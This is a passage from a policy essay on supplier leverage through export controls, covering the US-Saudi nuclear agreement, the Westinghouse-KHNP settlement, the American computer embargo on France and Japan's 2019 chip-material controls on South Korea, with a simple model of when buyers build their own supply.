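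The settlement ended Westinghouse's objection without changing the reactor, the customer or the inspections, which strongly suggests that Westinghouse was using Part 810 for commercial ends. The market limits are also hard to explain as a way to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, because they barred KHNP from North America and most of Europe, where that risk is low, but left it free to sell in the Middle East.

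The evidence that the US government used export controls as commercial leverage is weaker. The Department of Energy's answer to KHNP followed from its reading of its own rule, and Westinghouse could have claimed royalties under ordinary intellectual property law. But officials saw the dispute partly as a trade matter. The settlement came about a week after Washington and Seoul signed a memorandum on nuclear exports, and Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said it could lead to "hundreds of billions of dollars in cooperative projects", Power Technology reported.

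### South Korea's reaction and its wish to enrich

Korean officials first presented the settlement as a success. KEPCO's chief executive, Kim Dong-cheol, told The Korea Times (2025) that it had "finally opened doors" to bidding more aggressively for nuclear projects abroad, and the industry minister welcomed it. When the terms became public, critics called the contract humiliating, while its defenders said that Korea could not have exported reactors without an agreement with the Americans. The office of President Lee Jae-myung, whose predecessor's government had overseen the deal, told the industry ministry to investigate. KHNP confirmed the same week that it had given up its bid in Poland, and had already left contests in Sweden, Slovenia and the Netherlands.

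The dispute was about the American government's reliability as well as its motives. A Korean bidder could follow the published rule and still not know whether it could export, because that depended on whether a rival would cooperate.

South Korea also wants to make its own fuel. It runs more than two dozen reactors and buys all its enriched uranium abroad. Its 2015 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States allows it to enrich uranium to less than 20 per cent if a joint high-level commission agrees, but for ten years Washington opposed using that option. President Donald Trump reversed this position in November 2025. The two governments published a document in which Washington supported a process leading to Korean enrichment and reprocessing, and South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States.

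By September 2026 the United States and South Korea were negotiating the scope of a South Korean enrichment programme, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), and the United States did not intend to transfer any of its technology. South Korea had American political support but no agreed terms and no enrichment plant. The 2025 document does not make enrichment a reward for the investment, though a country that wants the same permission could reasonably conclude that investing would help it get that permission.

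### The gold standard

The "gold standard" is a buyer's binding promise, in its agreement for cooperation, not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. The UAE made that promise in 2009. Members of Congress often use the term to cover the Additional Protocol as well, an extra agreement with the IAEA. Ordinary safeguards focus on nuclear material a country has declared. The protocol gives inspectors access to more places, including centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and lets them ask to visit undeclared sites. The IAEA introduced it in 1997, after Iraq and North Korea showed that a country could hide a weapons programme from ordinary inspections.

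Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 American agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard. By contrast, the United States has asked its partners to adopt the Additional Protocol since George W. Bush's presidency, and all current partners have done so except Argentina and Brazil, which have their own regional inspection system.

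The UAE awarded the Barakah contract to KEPCO, so its promise did not bring an American reactor sale. The promise came with a clause that lets the UAE seek a revision if the United States gives a neighbouring country easier terms. American negotiators then asked Vietnam for the same promise. Talks opened in 2010, and the agreement took effect only in October 2014, with a non-binding statement that Vietnam intended to buy its fuel on the world market.

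| Partner and year of agreement | Enrichment and reprocessing | Additional Protocol | Power reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, 2009 | Binding promise to do neither | Required | Four from KEPCO |
| Vietnam, 2014 | Non-binding statement that it will buy fuel abroad | In force since 2012 | Contracts with Russia and Japan, cancelled in 2016 |
| South Korea, 2015 | Enrichment below 20 per cent if a joint commission agrees | In force since 2004 | Builds its own |
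| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | Enrichment possible after a two-year joint study | Not required | American AP1000s expected |

### How Saudi Arabia got different terms

Saudi Arabia has planned since 2017 to build two large reactors and negotiated with the United States for more than a decade. The talks stalled because Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment and reprocessing or adopt the Additional Protocol. Its energy minister said in 2023 that the country wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", although a study for the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency had called its known uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible.

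American politicians of both parties wanted strict terms. As a senator, the Republican Marco Rubio wrote a bill with the Democrat Ed Markey that would have required the gold standard and the Additional Protocol in any Saudi agreement. Rubio later became secretary of state in the administration that dropped both terms.

In November 2025, Trump and the Saudi crown prince announced a framework that made American companies Saudi Arabia's nuclear "partners of choice". American law requires the president to justify to Congress any nuclear cooperation agreement without the Additional Protocol, and the administration sent its justification that month. According to the Arms Control Association's magazine, the administration argued that cooperation would keep strategic competitors out and "reestablish our leadership in the global civilian nuclear energy market". It thus treats the sale itself as a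 security gain as well as a commercial one.

The final agreement lasts 30 years. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and every other part of the fuel cycle. These are mainly companies with American licences or funding, though the two governments can add others. According to FBC News, the deal calls for AP1000 reactors, a project worth tens of billions of dollars to Westinghouse. The Canadian uranium company Cameco and the investment firm Brookfield own Westinghouse. Two side letters remain secret, and one reportedly covers exclusive rights for American suppliers.

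Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium under the agreement if both governments consent in writing after a two-year joint study. The limit would be 5 per cent uranium-235, or up to 20 per cent after another study. Producing a kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium takes 227 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium. It takes about 43 SWU from 5 per cent material and about 16 from 20 per cent material, if the leftovers are returned at natural concentration.

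Press reports describe a possible "black box" enrichment plant, which Americans would build and run in Saudi Arabia without showing the Saudis how the centrifuges work. The Arms Control Association warns that knowledge could leak and that a Saudi government could seize the plant. The United States has never provided enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even as a black box. The agreement does not oblige it to do so, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said there is no near-term reason to enrich in a country with no reactors.

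Saudi Arabia accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA will carry out, in place of the Additional Protocol. Inspectors can visit the covered sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. The agreement covers the sites used for cooperation with the United States, so a mine or workshop that Saudi Arabia ran alone would apparently fall outside it, and inspectors would have no clear right to visit a suspected secret site. The agreement is thus stronger against diversion from American-supplied plants than against a hidden programme, which the crown prince's statement makes the greater worry.

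On 23 July 2026, after the signing, Trump wrote that the agreement was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. Diplomats had thought that Saudi recognition was close in 2023, before the war in Gaza. The nuclear agreement does not mention the accords, and Saudi Arabia insists on a path to a Palestinian state before it joins. Whatever its purpose, a condition added the day after the announcement gives a buyer reason to doubt the supplier's reliability.

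### Where the agreement stands

Wright signed the agreement on 20 July 2026, and his Saudi counterpart signed it two days later. Trump sent the text to Congress on 24 August without the Abraham Accords condition. The agreement meets the nine nonproliferation requirements of the Atomic Energy Act, which do not include the Additional Protocol, so Congress does not need to vote to approve it. It can take effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a resolution against it, and overriding a veto of that resolution would take two thirds of both houses.

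Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution on 15 October to block Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia. The Senate was due to vote on 8 December on whether to take it up, according to WGAU's *Senate vote will test support for Trump’s nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). The resolution needed only a simple majority to advance, but it was unclear whether the House would consider it, and Trump was expected to veto it.

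By early December 2026 both governments had signed the agreement, which was due to enter into force on 14 December. Before then they still had to exchange diplomatic notes confirming that they had met their legal requirements, and the administration continued to demand that Saudi Arabia join the accords. The IAEA's board must also approve the special safeguards before any joint nuclear work begins.

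The U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal will still face political risk after it takes effect. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the new Congress could make implementation difficult, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. Congress can attach conditions to later exports, as it once did with China.

### Do strict terms hand sales to Russia and China?

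Critics of the gold standard say that it drives customers to suppliers with looser conditions. Duchene and Hall (2015), in *Addressing Imbalances in US Nuclear Economic and Nonproliferation Policies*, argue that American companies enter markets late because their government spends years negotiating, and that the United States then loses both money and influence over safety and security. They say a uniform gold standard would likely be self-defeating, since many countries will not give up the right to enrich even if they have no plans to use it.

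Their market data do not test that claim well. They show that American exports of reactors and components held steady from 1994 to 2008 while the world market grew, so the American share fell, but the UAE did not sign the first gold standard agreement until 2009. Duchene and Hall also mention that foreign state-owned companies can offer extra benefits, and the Congressional Research Service adds that some foreign competitors have government protection against liability for accidents.

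Turkey and Egypt are a better test. Both ordered Russian reactors while they had agreements for cooperation with the United States that did not include the gold standard, so American companies could legally compete. Russia offered Egypt a $25 billion loan and agreed to finance and own the Turkish plant itself. Financing looks like the more important advantage in these cases. China is a less established competitor, and the power reactors it has completed abroad are all in Pakistan, which has no agreement for cooperation with the United States.

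Relaxing the terms has not reliably produced sales either. The Bush administration said its agreement with India would lead to reactor orders, but no American company has sold India a reactor since the two countries completed the agreement in 2008.

The Saudi talks support the critics' case in one respect. Saudi Arabia invited Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its two reactors, but no American ones. American companies could not have exported a reactor without an agreement, so the long dispute over terms kept them out. Washington could still have had some influence over a South Korean sale, because KHNP's reactor might have needed American consent, but it would have had much less over a Russian or Chinese one.

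Supporters of the Saudi agreement also warn that a rival might supply enrichment technology with weaker inspections. Menton and the Arms Control Association doubt this. Neither Russia nor China has given Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, despite existing nuclear cooperation with it. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of a reactor, so a customer with its own enrichment plant is worth less to it. Russia also supplies the fuel for Iran's Bushehr reactor on condition that Iran returns it after use, which is stricter than the terms of many American sales.

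The Saudi case thus gives some support to the claim about lost sales, but little to the claim that rivals would supply enrichment technology. The Quincy Institute (2024), a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argued that American concessions would not reduce Saudi Arabia's ties with China, which rest on strong economic interests.

### Do exceptions undo the norm?

Defenders of strict terms worry about what the next customer will ask for. Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said that the Saudi agreement would weaken safeguards and set "negative precedents for other states". A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations called it a slippery slope. WNYC reported Representative Brad Sherman's objection that the president was waging war on Iran to stop proliferation and should not assist it elsewhere "just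 because U.S. companies stand to make a profit".

The UAE's revision clause is the best evidence for this view, because it gives one customer a contractual reason to ask for whatever its neighbour receives. Customers without such a clause also compare terms, as South Korea did with Japan. But Washington changed its position on Korean enrichment eight months before it signed with Saudi Arabia, so the Saudi agreement did not cause that change. No country has yet obtained easier terms by citing the Saudi agreement, and most predictions of a chain reaction have not yet come true.

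Only two of 26 agreements meet the gold standard, so it was never much of a general norm. The Additional Protocol was, which makes the precedent there more serious. Since 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments coordinate their nuclear export rules, has asked its members to require the protocol, or a comparable regional arrangement, before supplying enrichment or reprocessing technology. The group's guidelines are not binding, but the United States pushed for this one. If the United States supplies Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology on weaker terms, it will have a harder time objecting when Russia or China does the same for another customer.

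Some specialists think the United States could have made the reactor deal without the enrichment clause. A Brookings analysis supported a leading role for American companies in the first Saudi reactors and Saudi investment in an enrichment plant in the United States, but opposed authorising an American-built plant in Saudi Arabia. Whether Saudi Arabia would have accepted such a deal is uncertain, since it had held out for enrichment for more than a decade and had less reason to compromise once the administration wanted the reactor orders.

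The administration aims to conclude 20 nuclear business deals worldwide, according to PBS News, and the Saudi text could be the model for them. Menton doubts that all of the text would work elsewhere, because safeguards that cover only cooperation with the United States would leave large gaps in a country that also buys from other suppliers.

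## When restrictions lead buyers to build their own supply

Saudi Arabia insisted for more than a decade on the right to enrich uranium, partly to match Iran, although it could have bought fuel for its planned reactors abroad. But a buyer with no interest in weapons may also benefit from paying for its own supply, and a short calculation shows when.

### What independence costs and what it saves

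Producing its own supply usually costs a buyer more than purchasing from an established supplier. Suppose the extra cost is c a year, the chance of a cut-off in any year is p, and a cut-off would cost the buyer L. Depending on the supplier then costs p × L a year on average, so building a plant saves money when p is above c / L. If the extra cost is $50 million a year and the loss is $1 billion, building saves money when the chance of a cut-off is above 5 per cent a year, or one every twenty years on average.

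Customers of American enrichment in the 1970s had a lower threshold. European enrichment cost an extra $2 million to $3 million a year and an idle reactor cost around $100 million, so a utility could justify the European price if it put the yearly chance of an American cut-off above 2 or 3 per cent.

Political use of export conditions raises p. In the $50 million example, a buyer might put the chance of an interruption through shortage or accident at 2 per cent a year and choose to buy. It then sees the supplier hold up another customer's licences during a diplomatic quarrel, and adds a 4 per cent yearly chance that a quarrel will interrupt its own supply. The combined chance is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96), or about 5.9 per cent, so the buyer should now build its own supply, even though the supplier has never missed a delivery to it.

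The decision to build is hard to reverse. If $40 million of the extra $50 million goes on repaying the cost of the plant, the buyer would save only $10 million a year by going back to the supplier once the plant exists. Going back would make sense only if the chance of a cut-off were below 1 per cent, so a supplier that lost the customer when that chance was 5 per cent would have to become far more dependable to win it back.

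Governments also value a national industry for its jobs, trained engineers, export sales and prestige. If a government thinks these are worth $30 million a year, the net cost of independence falls to $20 million and the threshold to 2 per cent. The supplier's conduct may then make little difference. A stockpile or a second foreign supplier also reduces the loss from a cut-off, often at lower cost than a new plant. A government that skips both and goes straight to a national champion, as France did with computers in 1966, probably wants the industry as well as the security.

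### American computers and the French bomb

France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and then built a nuclear force under its own command. The United States had already begun to withhold help. *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) lists an American refusal in 1958–59 to transfer a guidance system, and a statement by President John F. Kennedy in August 1963 that any assistance would depend on French nuclear policy and France's integration into NATO.

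On 20 April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson ordered controls to keep American help from reaching France's nuclear force. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) covers equipment sales, technical information, joint research and contacts between companies, including help through third parties. Officials were to block any help likely to significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of French warheads or missiles, or to identify the United States as a major supplier, but were not to restrict other cooperation unduly.

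The order mixed nonproliferation with alliance politics. It opposed new nuclear forces except those assigned to NATO, so France could in principle have ended the restriction by putting its weapons under the alliance. But President Charles de Gaulle wanted a force under French control alone, and France could not have ended the restriction by accepting inspections instead.

Late in 1964 Secretary of State Dean Rusk, in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, considered how the order applied to two kinds of French request. France had asked for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 under a 1959 defence agreement. Rusk accepted that a refusal would cause only minor technical inconvenience, but he urged approval because the French would see a refusal as breaking a firm commitment. No agreement between governments covered the other cases, two computer sales, so he saw no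 comparable political harm in blocking them and postponed his recommendation. A signed agreement thus protected the French supply of uranium-235, even though uranium-235 is more directly useful for making a bomb than a computer is.

That year two American companies, Control Data and IBM, announced computers faster than anything on sale, and the French atomic energy commission (CEA) was interested in them. Weapons designers use such computers to simulate explosions. The US government refused an export licence in May 1965.

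The two finance ministers, Michel Debré and Henry Fowler, reached a compromise in October 1966. The civil side of the CEA could buy American machines, and it received a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. The embargo stayed in force for the CEA's military applications division. France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968.

### Why France launched the Plan Calcul

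In 1966, de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a state programme to build a French computer industry. It set up a government office to run the programme and a company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), to make the machines. People often explain the plan as a response to the American embargo, and the timing fits, since the refusal came a year earlier.

The dates fit another explanation equally well, because France lost its main computer maker to an American owner before Washington refused the licence. That company, Compagnie des Machines Bull, was close to bankruptcy by early 1964. Time's *France Gored Bull* blames old-fashioned management. General Electric offered a reported $40 million for up to 20 per cent of the shares, but the French government blocked the offer, and the finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, called for "a purely French solution".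 No such solution worked, and General Electric took control of Bull later that year.

The Plan Calcul's targets are the best evidence of its cause, and they do not match what the American embargo withheld. According to Mounier-Kuhn, the plan aimed to build medium-sized business machines and remained very vague about a large computer, the P4. The weapons laboratory had been refused a scientific machine of the highest speed, which office computers would not have replaced. The plan also went ahead when the embargo eased. The American embassy in Paris reported it operative on 11 October 1966, the month of the Debré–Fowler compromise.

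Officials did consider the laboratory's problem. *Plan Calcul* (2022) draws on French archives that include a May 1966 note on the "very large computer", a statement of the CEA's position, and a paper on why the government had not chosen Bull-General Electric to lead the programme. That last question would hardly have arisen if Bull had still been French. IBM's hold on the market and the loss of Bull look like the main causes of the programme. The embargo probably made the spending easier to defend by adding a military reason to the industrial ones the government already had.

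The results were modest. CII's Iris 80 computer reached roughly the level of a mid-range IBM machine designed years earlier, and its Mitra 15 minicomputer sold nearly 8,000 units, most of them in France. The government had hoped to avoid what *Plan Calcul* calls an arsenal system, in which the state pays for an industry, runs it and buys its products, but it ended up doing all three. In the mid-1970s the government gave up on a separate national company and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, the successor to the company General Electric had bought.

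French customers meanwhile went on buying American computers. Control Data had 32 computers installed in France in 1969, including seven from the 6000 series, the 6600's product line. Mounier-Kuhn counts 148 large computers of all makes in the country that year, more than anywhere except the United States.

### The Control Data order of 1975

The clearest sign that the plan had not replaced American supply was that the weapons laboratory wanted a Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600. In 1974 Secretary of State Kissinger told the French that the United States would consider a request sympathetically, and the Defense Department indicated it had no objection. The French placed an order through Control Data's French affiliate.

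IBM objected strongly when it heard of the deal. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Cooperation with France*, a 1975 memorandum to Kissinger, explain that American officials had consistently told IBM such sales were forbidden. In 1974, IBM had asked whether to pursue French interest in a machine for weapons work, and the government had advised it not to, although Kissinger encouraged the French that same year. IBM followed the stated rule and lost the order to a competitor.

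When Control Data applied for a licence in July 1975, the officials who handled such cases hesitated. Their only written guidance was the 1964 order and the Debré–Fowler letters, and both ruled the sale out. Fowler had also cited the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to France as a legal reason for the policy. The treaty's parties promise not to encourage or take part in nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw little basis for reading it as support for the policy.

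Kissinger's advisers offered him three choices. He could ask the president to lift the embargo on advanced computers, make a single exception for Control Data, or approve one large computer and let the French choose the maker. They recommended the third, mainly to avoid a protest from IBM, but Kissinger rejected it.

By May 1976 Kissinger had changed his mind. In *Control Data Corporation Request for Export License*, he asked President Gerald Ford to approve the sale as an exception while leaving the 1964 policy unchanged. He argued that the French programme was now so advanced that refusal would slow it somewhat but not stop it. The French could try to get by with several less powerful American computers they already had. His proposal dealt with IBM's complaint by also covering a comparable machine from another American company. Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum.

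Kissinger also proposed telling the French only after a satisfactory state visit by Giscard, by then president. He hoped the gesture would make France more willing to tighten the suppliers' rules on exporting reprocessing plants. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had considered the same bargain the year before but doubted that one computer gave enough leverage. The computer restriction had begun as a way to limit the French bomb, but twelve years later its main use was as something to trade for French help in limiting other countries' bombs.

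### Japan's controls on chip materials

South Korea's response to a 2019 supply restriction is much better documented, because economists have monthly trade records for it. On 1 July, Japan's trade ministry announced tighter controls on three materials that South Korean companies needed. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans silicon wafers, photoresist is the light-sensitive coating used in printing circuits, and fluorinated polyimide goes into flexible displays. Japanese exporters could previously ship under one general licence. From 4 July they needed a separate licence for each contract, and a ministry official told the Associated Press (2019) that approval would take about 90 days on average.

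Japan gave security as its reason. The trade ministry, METI, says the change was meant to ensure proper export control. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for security trade controls, stresses that the three materials were already on international control lists and that the measure was not an embargo. The security case was plausible on its face, since hydrogen fluoride is also used to make nerve agents and the gas for uranium enrichment.

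But Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshihide Suga also cited a "lack of trust" after South Korea failed to offer what he called satisfactory solutions to a dispute over wartime labour before a summit in Osaka. In October 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered a Japanese steelmaker to pay about $88,000 each to four plaintiffs whom it had forced to work under Japanese colonial rule. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims. Takayama's *An Update of Licensing Policies and Procedures on Export Controls* rejects the charge of protectionism and quotes the ministry as citing both damaged trust and inadequate export management in South Korea. The South Korean Foreign Ministry calls the controls retaliation for the ruling.

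The end of the dispute supports the South Korean reading. Japan agreed to lift the controls when President Yoon Suk-yeol visited Tokyo on 16 March 2023, ten days after his government announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the plaintiffs. The two ministries had also held talks on export controls since 2019, so improved Korean controls may have contributed. But a supplier worried only about the resale of dangerous chemicals would have had no reason to wait for the labour settlement. The controls put Japanese sales at risk, so protecting those sales was not the motive.

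Japan's leverage was large compared with the trade involved. South Korea imported about $509 million of the three materials from Japan in 2018, and the industry that used them made up about a fifth of South Korean exports, or about $120 billion a year. The import figure counts whole customs categories, including some products the controls did not cover.

The controls also raised the perceived risk for goods they did not cover. In August Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations. Haggard and Kim, in *Disrupting Supply Chains*, cite Korean estimates that about half of all imports from Japan could face extra checks. South Korea bought more than half of its supply of 707 of these products from Japan, and its entire supply of 82.

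### How South Korea responded

Japan delayed the three materials for different lengths of time. It approved the first photoresist shipments in August and the first polyimide in September, and in December it allowed longer general licences for some photoresist. It held back liquid hydrogen fluoride for more than four months.

In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2023) used nearly three million monthly records to compare Japanese exports of the three materials to South Korea with Japanese exports of other products and to other countries, before and after July 2019. They estimated that the value of hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea was 87.9 per cent lower than the comparison predicts, and the quantity 97.5 per cent lower. They found no decline in exports of the other two materials, partly because the controls covered only some grades of each.

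The table sets these estimates beside import shares from Asia Business Daily's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2019 | Share in 2022 | Estimated effect on Japanese exports to South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32.2% | 7.7% | 87.9% lower |
| Photoresist | 88.3% | 77.4% | No decline |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 42.9% | 33.3% | No decline |

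Of the three materials Japan restricted, South Korea reduced its reliance on Japan most for hydrogen fluoride, which Japan held back longest. Hydrogen fluoride was also the easiest to replace, because China already supplied 63 per cent of South Korean imports in 2018, though not necessarily at the purity chipmakers need. Three materials are too few to separate the effect of a longer restriction from that of easier replacement. The shift lasted. According to Asia Business Daily's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*, hydrogen fluoride imports from Japan fell 86 per cent between 2018 and 2020, then rose 34 per cent in 2021 to about a fifth of their 2018 level. In 2022 they were worth $8.3 million.

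Some of South Korea's apparent diversification still relied on Japanese companies. South Korea bought more photoresist from Belgium, which Asia Business Daily describes as rerouting imports. Makioka and Zhang found that Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to the United States rose by 94.6 per cent, and they could not rule out that some of it went on to South Korea. Japanese companies also increased production inside South Korea. Moves like these still protect a buyer from Japanese licensing officials, which may be all that most buyers want.

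The South Korean government paid for much of the rest. Its budget for materials and components rose from 827 billion won in 2019 to 2.1 trillion won in 2020, and it offered another 2.5 trillion won in loans to buy stakes in foreign companies that had the technology. Soulbrain, a Korean chemical company partly funded by Samsung, finished a plant to make very pure hydrogen fluoride in early 2020 and roughly doubled its sales in two years. The American company DuPont announced a $28 million photoresist plant in South Korea.

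The South Korean companies did not need to invent much. Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026), in *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, studied listed Korean firms and found that those able to make the restricted materials expanded production and sold more, but did not increase their research spending. The subsidies did not raise research spending either, though recipients became more profitable. France had tried to create an industry where its companies were weak, while South Korea had companies that could already make hydrogen fluoride and lacked only a customer willing to switch. A supplier that restricts sales is much more likely to lose the market permanently when the buying country has this kind of unused skill.

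Independence also raised companies' costs. Jeong In-gyo, a trade professor at Inha University, said that companies had been paying 110 or 120 won for what could have cost 100. On $509 million of imports, a premium of 10 to 20 per cent comes to about $50 million to $100 million a year. A full cut-off that stopped only 1 per cent of a year's chip exports would cost about $1.2 billion. At that loss, the premium was worth paying if the yearly chance of a cut-off was above roughly 4 to 8 per cent, and a worse stoppage would lower that threshold. After July 2019, few Korean managers would have put the risk much below that.

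Actual losses were small. Haggard and Kim found no significant change in the profitability of the Korean chip sector between the third quarters of 2018 and 2019. In a September 2019 survey of 1,051 manufacturers, 78 per cent expected no effect, although 60 per cent of the chipmakers expected disruption at their subcontractors. So Korea was responding more to a possible loss than to an actual one. Japan lost most of a $73 million export market but little else. Shares in the hydrogen fluoride producer Stella Chemifa fell by 16 per cent in about five weeks, but Makioka and Zhang found no drop in Japanese production, partly because other buyers took the supply.

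South Korea still depends on Japan in some areas. TrendForce's *Memory Giant, Fragile Link* (2025) reports that South Korean memory makers rely on Japanese companies for the materials and equipment used to stack high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI chips. New products bring new dependencies, which a country cannot remove until it notices them.

### Do nuclear supply controls work?

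Trade statistics can show how far a buyer moved away from a supplier. The effect of nuclear controls is harder to measure because few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and those that did differed from the rest in many ways. Political scientists have compared many countries over several decades, and their results partly conflict.

Refusing to supply the most dangerous nuclear technology appears to make it harder for countries to acquire nuclear weapons. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire them if they received help with bomb design, weapons-grade material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants. These countries could skip design stages, learn from experienced people, and save money.

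Matthew Fuhrmann went further in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). Using more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000, he found that countries receiving ordinary peaceful assistance, including training and reactors, were also more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially when they faced security threats. On his account, a supplier cannot make nuclear assistance safe by withholding only the sensitive parts. Kroenig disputed this. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can sell reactors freely and refuse only enrichment and reprocessing, which is roughly what they have done.

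Neither result proves that assistance causes weapons programmes. A government that already wants a bomb may sign more agreements to get reactors and training. Both studies use statistical methods meant to account for such differences, but nobody can observe a government's private intentions.

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why the effect of threats is easy to underestimate. Using a global sample for 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions, it finds that sanctions rarely stopped a weapons programme that was already under way. But since the late 1970s, when American law made the threat credible, countries that depended heavily on the United States had mostly not started one. The countries that went ahead anyway had little to lose, so the sanctions actually imposed make the policy look like a failure. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy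 Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) adds that a civil nuclear programme gives a country more to lose from sanctions and makes a secret weapons project more likely to be noticed, which offsets much of the technical help the civil programme provides.

Miller's argument depends on buyers continuing to rely on foreign supply. A country that builds its own supply is no longer exposed to the threat that deterred it from seeking weapons, so each use of leverage for a lesser purpose can weaken that deterrent by encouraging buyers to become self-sufficient. Brazil illustrates this risk, since it began its uninspected programme after its inspected one came under pressure.

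Lisa Langdon Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that export controls pushed governments that kept pursuing nuclear weapons towards slower and less efficient ways of making bomb material. Delay is valuable because governments change, and Brazil and Argentina both ended their secret efforts after the military left power. Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *Supply to Deny* (2020) that supplying civil nuclear technology helped the United States win support for nonproliferation rules. Statistical studies that treat assistance only as a source of technical skill miss this benefit.

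Competition among suppliers can limit what they are able to refuse. Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that without a cartel, suppliers compete more as their number grows, which lets buyers play them off against one another. In her account, great powers can restrain the market most easily when one of them dominates the world, and least easily when there are several. She uses this to explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons, when some analysts had predicted twenty-five or more.

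Choi (2012), in *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*, also finds that competition among suppliers can weaken safeguards, but argues that a lack of competition is dangerous too. He compared three sets of exports from the 1960s and 1970s. Canada and the United States competed hard for India, a large and attractive market, and weakened their safeguards conditions. The Soviet Union faced no competition in North Korea and paid little attention to the risk. In South Korea, where competition was moderate, the United States persuaded Canada to agree on strict conditions and kept France from supplying a reprocessing plant. Choi concludes that moderate competition gives the best results. The three cases cannot establish this, because the countries also differed in size, alliances and dependence on their suppliers.

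Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) seems to contradict the emphasis on markets. He found that suppliers' strategic position best explained who gave sensitive help, and he found no support in the data for economic motives. The studies may concern different decisions. A government that hands over an enrichment plant takes a large strategic risk that a sale rarely justifies. A government that drops one safeguards clause to win a reactor contract may barely notice the risk. West Germany's sale to Brazil is hard to classify because it included both sensitive plants and eight reactors.

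Few countries have developed their supply entirely on their own. By Choi's count, about 27 countries have tried to obtain enrichment or reprocessing, and nearly 80 per cent of them imported at least the core components. Buyers refused by one supplier have usually turned to another before building alone. On the whole, this research supports the view that controls delay weapons programmes and deter some countries from starting them. The claim that refusals provoke weapons programmes is based mainly on individual cases such as Brazil's, and in those cases the governments usually had military reasons as well.

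### How much leverage a supplier can use

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), by Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, models how buyers respond to a dominant country that can threaten to suspend trade or financial services. Large-scale production makes the country's goods cheap but also leaves buyers with poor alternatives, so its leverage grows with its efficiency. Each buyer can protect itself by favouring other suppliers, at some cost. When many do so separately, the dominant supplier loses scale, everyone pays more, and the world market splits further than the buyers would have chosen together.

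A supplier's leverage rises steeply as it approaches complete control of an input. Under a standard formula from trade economics, losing a supplier that provides a share s of a buyer's purchases multiplies the buyer's cost for that input by (1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1)), where σ measures how easily the buyer can switch between sources. Japan's share of South Korean photoresist imports fell from 93.2 per cent in 2018 to 77.4 per cent in 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased*, and to 65.4 per cent in 2024, according to SemiMedia (2025). If σ is 5, an illustrative value, losing Japan would have raised South Korea's cost for imported photoresist by 96 per cent in 2018, 45 per cent in 2022 and 30 per cent in 2024.

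South Korea still bought most of its photoresist from Japan in 2024, but on this calculation Japan had lost about two thirds of its leverage. The first alternative source weakens the dominant supplier most, so a buyer can gain a lot of security without building a complete domestic industry. Governments now paying for national AI programmes may not need to replace American chips to weaken the threat of losing them.

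The buyer's threshold also limits how often a supplier can use its position. In the first example, the buyer builds its own supply once the yearly chance of a cut-off passes 5 per cent. If accidents and shortages account for 2 per cent, the perceived chance of a deliberate cut-off can rise to about 3 per cent, or one in 33 years, before the supplier loses the customer. The buyer's loss is the same whether the supplier stops deliveries out of fear of a weapon or over a court ruling, so both risks count towards the same 3 per cent. A safety condition that the supplier states clearly in advance adds much less to the total, because a buyer that intends to comply can mostly discount that risk.

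## Selling exceptions to AI chip controls

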